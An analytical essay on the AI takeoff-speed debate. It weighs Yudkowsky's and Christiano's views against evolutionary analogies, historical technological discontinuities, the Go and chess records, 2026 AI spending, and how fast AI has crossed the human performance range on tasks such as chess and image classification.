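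Yudkowsky was not persuaded that the cultural explanation makes a jump less likely. He told Ngo that AI would have other sources of sudden change that humans lacked. For instance, developers could run more and more of an AI, while human brains can't combine into a larger one. Ngo answered that it was hard to give a trained network more computation when using it. This was reasonable in 2021, but developers have since built models that use more computation on harder questions.

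Yudkowsky also took culture as evidence that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth path for AI only because they don't know the details yet. He thinks that if human history had a strange threshold, we should guess that the history of AI will have some too.

Ngo gave a reason to expect fewer. People can do whatever an AI can't, so a system that lacks one important skill may still be useful as part of a team. Our ancestors had no other intelligent species to fill in for them. Ngo thought they would have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from one. Yudkowsky agreed that people would combine their work with whatever AI could do, but he thought this was why AI would have little effect on world output before AGI. He expected businesses to be content with the money they could make from human work plus one new ability.

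Ngo makes a good point about usefulness and identifies a real difference between an AI product and an animal that has to survive by itself. The point is a weaker argument against a jump in what AI can do without people, because an AI that could work without them would have no gaps left for them to fill.

### Did evolution miss an easy improvement?

Ngo had earlier examined Christiano's reply in more detail, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks it holds only if evolution missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He gave the first condition a 50% probability and the second 30%.

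By a simple change, Ngo meant one that moderately strong selection for culture could bring about in roughly 100,000 years. To decide how likely that was, he asked why other animals have so little culture and considered these explanations:

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Probability that this is the main reason | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful until other mental and social skills are near human level | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly even if developers aim at it |
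| Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | Christiano's explanation is right about evolution |
| Culture is too complicated to acquire without those other skills | 15% | Developers may add important skills quickly once an AI has the skills they depend on |

Ngo's evidence that culture is of little use at first is work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will last through ten holders on average, counting the inventor. At 95% it lasts through twenty, and at 99% through a hundred. If a species gradually became better at copying, its culture could therefore suddenly become much more valuable.

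A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish is easier to learn than building a house, so the number of skills a group can keep may rise gradually even if each skill has its own threshold. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive. He thought accurate copying would matter more when people need one skill to learn the next, which is how technology usually accumulates.

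There are also clear reasons why selection might have failed to favour culture. Language is useless to its only speaker, and listeners risk being deceived. Yet animals have evolved to help one another despite similar difficulties, often by helping relatives first, and Laland suggests that language also started among relatives. If a little culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees than the help they do give each other, it is odd that they never developed it. Ngo still gave the highest probability to the explanation that selection didn't favour culture, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees for a few thousand years and getting some useful cultural skills.

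Ngo was more doubtful about engineers. AI researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple ones. He also suspected that someone who had never seen culture would not have predicted how much it would do for an ape. Researchers can at least study people for ideas, although he thinks this has told them little so far about how intelligence works.

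Overlooking a good idea could matter more as computing power grows. In some fields, a good idea mostly replaces computing power, so faster chips reduce the effect of finding it late. But if an idea makes better use of computing power, finding it after computing power has grown a thousandfold may produce a much larger jump than finding it early. Ngo was very uncertain which case applies to AI, but guessed that AI had been moving towards the second.

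One reader multiplied Ngo's probabilities and found only a 15% chance that both answers are yes, assuming they are independent. The reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he wasn't sure the debate had identified the right questions, and that there were many other considerations. That is a sensible reason for caution. The 15% is also just the chance that one particular rebuttal works as Ngo states it, and a slow takeoff could still happen if that rebuttal fails.

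### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah thought the question about simple changes missed Christiano's point. He said there must have been fairly simple changes, since humans did evolve. For him, the important difference is that natural selection was not selecting for culture, whereas people will select AI systems for being useful.

Shah compared evolution to his own studies. If he spent years on physics and then needed abstract algebra for his research, he would learn it very quickly because he already knew so much mathematics. A graph of his ability in algebra would show a jump, while his ability in physics would have risen smoothly. It would be strange to explain the jump by saying that he had overlooked algebra, because he had been trying to learn physics. Shah thinks it is equally misleading to say that evolution overlooked culture.

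Shah doesn't think Christiano's argument depends on engineers being especially clever. He would expect continuous progress even if engineers were no better than natural selection at finding improvements, as long as they kept choosing the more useful system. He added that great cleverness can produce jumps, as it did when physicists understood enough to build nuclear weapons.

Ngo replied that culture eventually helps a species reproduce, so one could equally say that evolution was optimising badly for reproduction. To avoid arguing over wording, he proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys by always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. He asked whether the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Shah thought they would, if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture.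 Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt as ours.

Shah is right that Christiano's reply depends mainly on what is being selected for. But developers train AI to predict text or to do well on tasks they can score, rather than directly for usefulness, and then find out what else it can do. GPT-3 acquired many of its skills this way. Ngo thinks training could repeat some of evolution's mistakes, because nobody knows how to specify every ability that matters. Companies do compare finished models and keep the more useful ones, which is the kind of selection Christiano has in mind. But that will smooth progress only if training produces models of intermediate usefulness for them to choose from.

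### How a threefold difference could make takeoff short

Tom Davidson uses the comparison to argue that takeoff could be short even without a jump. He supposes that chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy even if someone had bred them for it, whereas humans can do all of them. He estimates that human brains have about three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons, as chimpanzee brains. An AI might therefore need to become only three times as large to go from doing less than 20% of the tasks to doing all of them.

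A widely used rule for training language models is to increase the training data in proportion to the model's size. A model three times as large needs about three times as much data, so training it takes roughly nine or ten times as much computation. Davidson thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year by then, and could grow a hundredfold. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months at fivefold a year and six months at a hundredfold. AI might also gain more than apes did from the same increase in size, because a larger model gets more data in proportion to its size, while humans spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do.

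This assumes that a chimpanzee bred for useful work would still be bad at it. Christiano's remark about the crow implies nearly the opposite. If he is right, an AI equivalent of a chimpanzee could already do far more than 20% of the tasks, and the interval would be longer because it would have started earlier.

Davidson uses the comparison between chimpanzees and humans as one reason not to dismiss a very short takeoff. Even if progress is continuous, he puts the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%. He doesn't base his main forecast on the comparison. His best guess is that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, because it is unevenly good at different kinds of work. It can remember enormous amounts and never gets tired, so it may take over some tasks long before it can manage the rest. A comparison by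 brain size misses this unevenness because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

### How much one case can establish

We should also be careful about inferring from our own existence that general intelligence is easy for evolution to find. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a billion, anyone asking the question would live on a planet where it had. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* discusses work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on this problem. They note that some ways of reasoning about observers favour worlds with many observers, which would make it more likely that intelligence is easy to find. Complex learning and memory also evolved separately in several groups of animals, which points the same way, though none of those animals went on to build a civilisation.

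Yudkowsky's argument partly holds even if our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, because human brains still show that a fairly small change in design can eventually have an enormous effect. But how lucky they were greatly affects how often we should expect researchers to come across such a change. We have only one example, and much of its effect may have come from culture, which AI systems can draw on from the start.

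Unlike human evolution, AI development has also already produced systems that millions of people find useful despite large gaps in their abilities. That makes it harder to treat an AI just short of human level as the equivalent of a chimpanzee. It doesn't rule out a later design that overtakes these systems as abruptly as humans overtook other apes. The comparison doesn't show whether such a design would catch engineers unprepared, because that depends on how thoroughly they have already searched for improvements, and apes weren't searching for ways to improve themselves.

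## Whether AI research leaves large gains unfound

Many thousands of people now earn a living by trying to improve AI, whereas apes weren't trying to improve their brains. If these people look in the right places, they should soon find any easy change that has a large effect. Christiano's expectation of a smooth takeoff relies on them doing so, because a big improvement that everyone had overlooked could take AI past human ability soon after its discovery.

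### Efficiency in research

A stock market is efficient if nobody can reliably get rich from public information, because other investors have already acted on it. Similarly, a research field is efficient if so many people have a reason to look for improvements that no large, easy one stays undiscovered for long. Participants in the debate call such a field crowded. In Christiano's model, a few people working on a neglected problem can make big jumps, but a large, well-funded field finds the easy improvements soon after they become possible and then advances in small steps.

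Christiano's forecast allows for any number of small oversights in AI research, but a single large one near human level could make it wrong. Suppose that ordinary research makes AI training three times as efficient every year. Finding an overlooked trick that saves 10% of the computation would then bring progress forward by about a month, while finding one that cuts the computation by a factor of a thousand would add more than six years of ordinary progress at once. If that happened near human level, the systems that came before might have been too weak to transform the economy. Even then, a jump wouldn't be certain, because the first version might use the new trick badly.

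Efficient research doesn't always produce smooth progress, either. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, pointed out in the discussion of the 2021 transcripts that progress can be smooth in expectation but still happen in jumps. If 100 teams each spend $1 million on a long shot, 99 might get nothing while one makes something worth $110 million. The investors as a group would earn 10%, an ordinary return for a risky investment, so nobody would have overlooked an easy profit, but the one success would still be a jump. Christiano's argument therefore requires most improvements to be small, as well as quickly found.

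Kosoy also asked why a larger field should progress more smoothly and not just faster. Suppose an idea is worth 20 years of progress in a small field. If ten times as many people make ordinary progress ten times as fast, the same idea is worth only two years, so it stands out less on a graph. But it adds as much ability as before, and an idea big enough to take AI from below human level to far above it would still do so. Kosoy also suspects that smooth progress is partly what makes a field grow, because people join when there are many small improvements that an ordinary researcher can find and somebody will pay for. If so, the number of people in AI is evidence of what progress is like today, but much weaker evidence about whether it will stay that way.

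### Why investors may miss a valuable idea

A company can estimate what a larger model will be worth from what the last one earned, but it has no such basis for valuing an idea that nobody has had yet. One reader of the transcripts thought this was the real disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expects people to see in advance how to reach AGI, so that research on it earns something like a normal return. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive insight may look strange and attract no money until it works. Another reader added that more funding wouldn't necessarily help, because a researcher may have good reasons for confidence in her approach that come from years of specialised work and that she can't quickly explain to investors or colleagues.

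Yudkowsky compared investors to the natural selection that made cheetahs fast. Selection kept improving cheetahs' muscles and tendons rather than their general intelligence, although intelligence eventually allowed people to build machines faster than any animal. He thought an average human investor would also have backed muscles and tendons. When Christiano remarked that nobody had been investing in better cheetahs, a reader replied that people had done nearly that for thousands of years by breeding horses, since states depended on cavalry and spent fortunes on it. Horses bred for short sprints now reach about 55 miles an hour, which is still slightly slower than a cheetah, and people who want to travel fast use cars or planes instead.

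Horse breeding shows that people can spend heavily on one approach for centuries while a far better one lies outside it, but not that they missed a cheap improvement. Nobody in 1500 could have built a useful car at any price. When engines became good enough, several inventors built cars within a few years of each other, which is roughly what Christiano's model predicts.

Yudkowsky also doubted that investors are as far-sighted as Christiano's argument requires. In a September 2021 conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he cited the sharp fall in share prices linked to Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company whose troubles he had read about several weeks earlier. He thought investors had also reacted late to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Far more people can trade shares than can build AI, so if even stock markets adjust late, he saw no reason to expect the effects of AI investment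 to arrive early and smoothly. Christiano replied the next day that the market had fallen only 1.5% since Friday, after falling 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and told readers to draw whatever lesson they liked.

The episode is weak evidence for either of them, because share prices in an efficient market should move suddenly when there is real news. Also, nobody can buy an undiscovered algorithm, whereas investors can sell shares in a troubled company as soon as they read about it.

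Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies have rarely sat unused for years before a sudden breakthrough, but he lists a few exceptions. Suitcase makers had access to wheels long before they put them on suitcases. In 2025, baseball players took up the "torpedo" bat, which has more wood where the batter tends to hit the ball. A carpenter could have made one a century earlier. His other examples are Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists were splitting uranium atoms by 1934 but didn't realise it until the end of 1938.

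The torpedo bat is a better example than it looks, because professional teams spend heavily on tiny advantages and still missed it, but the advantage it gives is also tiny. Of these examples, only Bitcoin and the nuclear chain reaction had effects large enough to compare with those of AGI, and neither came from a field with nearly as much funding as AI has now.

### Underinvestment and overhangs

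A field can also leave gains unclaimed by spending too little on ideas it already has. Kokotajlo said in the discussion of the transcripts that the AI methods of 2021 would quite likely produce something extremely powerful with less than a ten-million-fold increase in computation. If so, he argued, the AI industry was not an efficient market. On Christiano's view, AGI in 2030 would mean that the world economy doubled between 2025 and 2028 and was doubling again in 2029. Kokotajlo saw no sign in 2021 that such growth was coming.

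A forecaster can respond to this tension by no longer predicting either early AGI or a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo said that Christiano and Cotra mostly became more doubtful that AGI would arrive within ten years, while he became more doubtful that takeoff would be slow. He also recalled Christiano saying that if AGI did come that soon, takeoff would probably be fast.

The argument is strongest if the missing computation is modest. Suppose that the largest training run costs $5 million, and that the same methods would give AGI with a thousand times as much computation. At unchanged prices, AGI would cost $5 billion, which is very little for something that could do most of the world's work. Investors may sensibly leave it unbuilt because they don't know that it would work, but their ignorance doesn't make a jump less likely. How they learn matters more, because if each larger model makes them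 slightly more confident, they will raise spending over several years and the gap will close gradually.

An overhang, or stock of unused computation, can also build up while researchers lack a method that would use it. If the computation used in the largest training run quadruples every year, researchers who find a method five years late can start with about a thousand times as much computation as they would have had on time. Their first serious attempt to use the method may then produce a system that would otherwise have taken years of hardware growth. Unused knowledge can accumulate too, and Byrnes expects this to happen with neuroscience papers.

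In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage found something like this in Go. DeepMind tested AlphaGo on various amounts of hardware, and more hardware alone took it from amateur to professional level. Brundage thought that if the project had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Ten or twenty years earlier, they probably couldn't have produced a superhuman player at all. But he also suggested that the project had perhaps only just become worth attempting when DeepMind began it, in which case the overhang never had time to build up. Efficient research prevents large overhangs in this way, because somebody tries each method as soon as the hardware makes it barely worthwhile.

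### Where a crowded field ends

Kosoy mainly objected that how crowded a field is depends on where we draw its boundary. Small startups sometimes make enormous profits from something large companies failed to do. Christiano's defenders can reply that the field wasn't crowded, because only the startup was working on its particular problem. But they could equally have drawn the boundary around software as a whole, which was crowded. Likewise, few people were building aeroplanes when the Wright brothers began, but more were working on flight if we include balloons and airships.

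She imagined someone defending the model after a sudden takeoff by saying that AI was crowded, but the decisive advance came from Technology X, which only one small group had been working on. If defenders can choose how narrowly to define the field after the event, no jump will ever count against the model.

One reply was to judge startups as a group, including the failures, rather than single out the winners. If startups as a whole earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, investors would be missing large gains, and the model would be false. If startups earned 10%, the difference could be payment for risk. But as the example of the 100 teams shows, average returns can be ordinary even when a few teams succeed suddenly, so the reply is a better argument for efficiency than for smooth progress.

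Another participant argued that startups are too small to matter here. The best had become billion-dollar companies within a few years, but as of 2021 none had reached a trillion dollars in less than a decade. An AI project that rivalled the rest of the world would have to produce trillions. Jumps in narrow fields also tend to cancel out when we average over a broader one. Kosoy found this helpful, but she asked how we should take the average, since by some measures even the Manhattan Project was a small step for military technology overall. If a few advances have most of the impact, averaging won't remove the jumps that matter.

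Christiano's answer was to define the field by its task. He said he would be surprised if a neglected technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at anything people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He agreed that this happens sometimes, but said it accounts for a minority of progress. His answer addresses the most serious part of the objection, because we can name the task in advance. If a small group with an unknown method suddenly outperforms every LLM at scientific research, Christiano will have been wrong, even if few people were working on that method.

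He added that most new ideas start out worse than what they replace, so people in a large field can watch them catch up. Kosoy thought the warning might be short, because turning an idea into a working program takes less work than building a machine. A dangerous AI might also need no user interface, customers or permission from regulators, so it could matter while still a laboratory prototype. She wouldn't have been very surprised to see a Technology X within a decade. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years, but rather unlikely within five.

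Christiano made a small exception for secret projects. Such a project might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, though he thought even this was becoming rarer. Byrnes allows a similar amount, 30 person-years, for the final stretch to superintelligence. Christiano can therefore accept that a project of that size might stay hidden, but he would deny that so little work could take AI so far.

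Kosoy doubted that economic data could settle that. She imagined a world where a particle collider really could destroy the Earth, but whose economic history might look just like ours. It would be odd to argue there that the collider was safe because it cost too small a share of world output. Someone replied that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could also earn billions of dollars, so, unlike the collider, it should have valuable predecessors. That reply is fair if ability increases gradually, but it leaves open whether ability would increase gradually under a new method.

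### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, tried to find out how common jumps are. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused one, chose measures that each invention could have affected, and collected historical records. For each record they worked out how many years early it came:

years early = (new value − last value) / previous yearly progress − years since the last value

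In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early. They called a jump moderate if it came at least ten years early and large if it came at least 100 years early. They also called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

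Of the 38 trends examined, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, and 12 (32%) contained a large, robust one. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps, which on average accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. As AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges, they had no formal procedure for choosing cases, and the sample is likely to be heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. But they studied some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps outside those periods. In a separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities* puts 12 of 50 technologies in the "big" category. It supposes that a third of these might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8%.

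The kind of measure made a large difference. The table includes jumps from trends too unclear to count as robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
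| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features and rarer in measures closer to what people wanted, which is roughly what Christiano would expect. But six performance measures is a very small sample, and Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, lists as an open question whether trends jump less when more people are trying to improve them.

Several of the ten events also had little to do with overlooked ideas. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired a shell 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. Artillery makers may have been able to do this for some time without having a reason to, since the gun was useful mainly for frightening Parisians. The first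 intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must be extremely fast to cross an ocean.

High-temperature superconductors are better evidence for Byrnes. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only when it is cold enough. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that no material could do this above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and the following year another passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. Physicists had wanted warmer superconductors for decades, but their best theory gave them little reason to test the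 right materials. AI researchers could make the same mistake if the success of LLMs convinces them that no very different method is worth trying.

Progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, including superconductors, at least one change coincided with a jump. Kosoy had similarly suggested that a new idea changes the slope of a curve more often than it lifts the curve suddenly. Another participant thought that many new ideas do neither, because a steady trend already depends on them. For instance, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because engineers found a new technique each time the old one reached its limit.

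Algorithms might improve in bigger jumps than machines do, since a better algorithm is very easy to copy. A simple way to sort a list of *n* items takes about *n*² steps, while a good one takes about *n* log₂ *n*. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against 20 million. Christiano answered that researchers usually find a fairly good algorithm early and then improve it slowly. He guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, on the algorithmic problems people care about. AI Impacts' figure for all its trends, on the same kind of scale, was 16%. His guess looks reasonable given how the group chose its sample.

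AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps, worth a century or more of progress, occurred on average only about once per trend every thousand years. But if AI is improving quickly, an advance worth five or ten years of progress could take it all the way from useful assistant to superintelligence. AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years, so its study shows that enormous jumps are rare but not how often these smaller ones occur.

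### AlphaGo

Go is the most disputed example from AI itself. Players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start to have an even game. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that the best programs had improved by about one stone a year, but progress was uneven. In a series of matches against strong young players that ended in 2000, the handicap programs needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and in another period it didn't fall for three years.

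AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs and, in October 2015, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Five months later it defeated Lee Sedol. Brundage thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, but not all experts had expected a long wait. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by one year. Other programs were also improving quickly just before the match, and Facebook's had gained two or three grades in a few months by using neural networks.

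Christiano first estimated the jump at about five years of progress. He measured it up to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without human games, because AlphaGo was still a prototype when it won. Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure, so Christiano repeated the calculation with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He took off a few years for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by games between versions of the same program, but his final guess was still about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

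He explained the jump by the lack of earlier investment in Go. Most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups, as *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* also reports, whereas AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. The difference in hardware was even greater. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, an event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores. Less than a year later, AlphaGo played its match on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage noted that the version of AlphaGo with the least hardware was only slightly better than the leading programs of the time.

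Chess fits this explanation. Programmers had put much more work into it, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the ratings equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The biggest jump, in 2008, equaled four years and came partly from faster computers, which the raters introduced at the same time as a strong new program. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the ratings cover programs on standard hardware and leave out DeepMind's AlphaZero, and because two board games can't establish a general rule about investment.

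Yudkowsky worried that stones had been chosen as the measure in hindsight, as he did about other smooth graphs. Christiano replied that the graph he used predated AlphaGo. Hindsight is still a real danger, because a forecaster can nearly always find a curve that removes a jump. AI Impacts found that the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic. The fairest test is therefore a curve that somebody drew beforehand. Yamashita's curve passes that test for the date at which programs would overtake people, but the earlier trend did not show how far ahead they would be two years later.

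Kosoy's boundary problem also applies here. Go programming was a tiny field, but DeepMind belonged to Google, and the neural networks it used came from a much larger and richer field. The jump happened when people brought money and methods from that larger field into a neglected area. AGI is the main goal of the larger field, so no richer field could supply money and methods in the same way. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a cleverer idea alone would not be enough for a similar jump in AGI, and that to expect one he would have to claim that few people will be working on the most valuable uses of AI. A jump could still come from a neglected area within AI that turns out to matter more than the rest of the field.

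### What the money of 2026 is buying

AI had ample funding by 2026. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That was 77% more than in 2025. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

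Spending on this scale weakens Kokotajlo's argument from 2021. Companies can no longer multiply their investment by a thousand when they discover that known methods work. Even a hundredfold increase would cost about $73 trillion, nearly all of the world's output in 2019. Some underinvestment may remain, but it can't produce a sudden rise in spending like the one that preceded the atomic bomb.

This spending also makes large oversights less likely near the methods that companies already use. An idea that saved a tenth of the money would be worth more than $70 billion a year, so thousands of engineers have a strong reason to look for it. Christiano noticed the effect on a smaller scale in 2021, when he said that new ideas in deep learning increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size would have.

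But most of the money pays for chips and data centres, and buying those is not the same as searching for a different kind of algorithm. At $500,000 a year for each researcher, Byrnes's 30 person-years would cost $15 million, about 0.002% of the four companies' planned spending. The companies could fund many such projects or none with little effect on the total, so we can infer very little from it about how well anyone has searched outside LLMs. Superconductor researchers missed the ceramics because their theory led them to look elsewhere, and more money for the same experiments would not have helped them much.

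AI research is probably fairly efficient around LLMs, but we don't know how efficient it is further away. High spending probably still lowers the chance of a jump from a method unrelated to LLMs, because any new method that shows promise can now attract money and staff very quickly. But the spending would also make such a jump larger if the method could run on the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips that companies are buying for LLMs.

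## How fast AI has crossed the human range, and where algorithmic gains come from

An enormous stock of chips could already exist to run a new method, but whether the method would carry AI past human ability in one step also depends on how wide the human range is. The human range on a task is the span from a weak or average person to the best one. If it is narrow, a moderate improvement could take AI across it, leaving hardly any time when AI was good enough to transform the economy but not yet better than everyone. If it is wide, even a big improvement might leave AI somewhere in the middle.

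### How far apart people are

Yudkowsky thinks the human range of intelligence is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and leaves the rest for minds far beyond any human. He argues that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor tuning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right, where Yudkowsky would put a computer the size of a planet.

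AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range of human ability is wide compared with everything below it, at least when measured by what people can do. William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the median practitioner of many skills is often much closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

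These ratios depend heavily on the test. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, even though the runners' bodies are the same in both races. A tenfold difference in research output might likewise come from a small difference in ability, if a slightly better researcher can finish many projects that others have to abandon.

But the similarity of human brains doesn't show that the step from average to the best human ability is easy either, as AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* argues. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, so people would differ in intelligence whether or not brains were easy to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine is much more likely to make it worse than adding a random part is to make it better. A brain-dead person has much the same brain structure as a living one, but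 that doesn't mean an AI as capable as the first is nearly as capable as the second. AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument also weakens its own evidence, because if people would vary a lot in any case, their variation tells us little about how fast AI will improve.

A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay asked about John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and modern computing. His brain was roughly the same size as anyone else's, but he was far better at developing technology than a person of average intelligence. Christiano answered that his explanation of the gap between chimpanzees and humans also applies here, though somewhat less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He thought the lesson otherwise depended on why people vary in ability.

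He then tried a comparison with running. In one half-marathon, the standard deviation of the finishing times was more than 10% of the total. (Someone one standard deviation above the median beats about 84% of people, and someone two above beats about 98%.) On that scale, the four standard deviations between an ordinary person and von Neumann would be like making a car go 50% faster. Each 50% gain in the land speed record took roughly eight years, so if information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, AI would cross that gap in about ten months. Christiano was surprised by how quick this was, and remarked that the analogy no longer seemed very good to him now that it appeared to undermine his point. The analogy is loose, but even if we accept it, ten months of steady improvement would be fast without being discontinuous.

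Another reader used Yudkowsky's line to make a forecast. If GPT-2 (2019) was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) was above the village idiot, an AI equal to Einstein should have followed within about a year. But LLMs don't have a single place on the line. GPT-4 could write a passable essay on almost any subject and still made mistakes that few adults would make. Such an uneven system crosses the human range at different times for different tasks, so we can only measure crossings one task at a time.

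### Crossing times from chess to programming

AI Impacts has measured how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program seems to have played at about 800 Elo, the level of a beginner. The crossing took about 49 years, ending in 2006 when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating through 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. The start date is uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a graph by Moravec, who gave no source for it.

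Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for draughts. Progress was much faster in recognising the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs needed only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

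| Task | From first attempt to beginner | From beginner to best |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years |
| Classifying photographs | over 14 years | 3 years (untrained to trained person) |

If people occupy a small stretch of Yudkowsky's line, AI should take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and a short time to cross it. Among these examples, only image classification fits that pattern. The board games may be misleading, because a programmer gives a chess program the rules and a perfect view of the board, so it never has to learn what a child already knows before learning chess. A program that classifies photographs has to learn how to see, and general intelligence may be more like seeing in this respect. However, the trained people in the ImageNet comparison had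 only practised with the categories, so those three years cover a much smaller difference in skill than the one between a beginner and a chess champion.

Progress in computer chess also didn't speed up as programs passed the best human players. Their ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. A straight line through the earlier ratings would have predicted the later ones quite well.

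Other tasks lie in between. AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game, according to AI Impacts (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs that look for diabetic eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it, so the last stretch is not always quick. IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the show's best player in 2011.

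In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander notes that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children with a large handicap to beating the world's best, but only six months to get from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol. Both Yudkowsky and his critics can therefore cite Go, depending on which period they measure.

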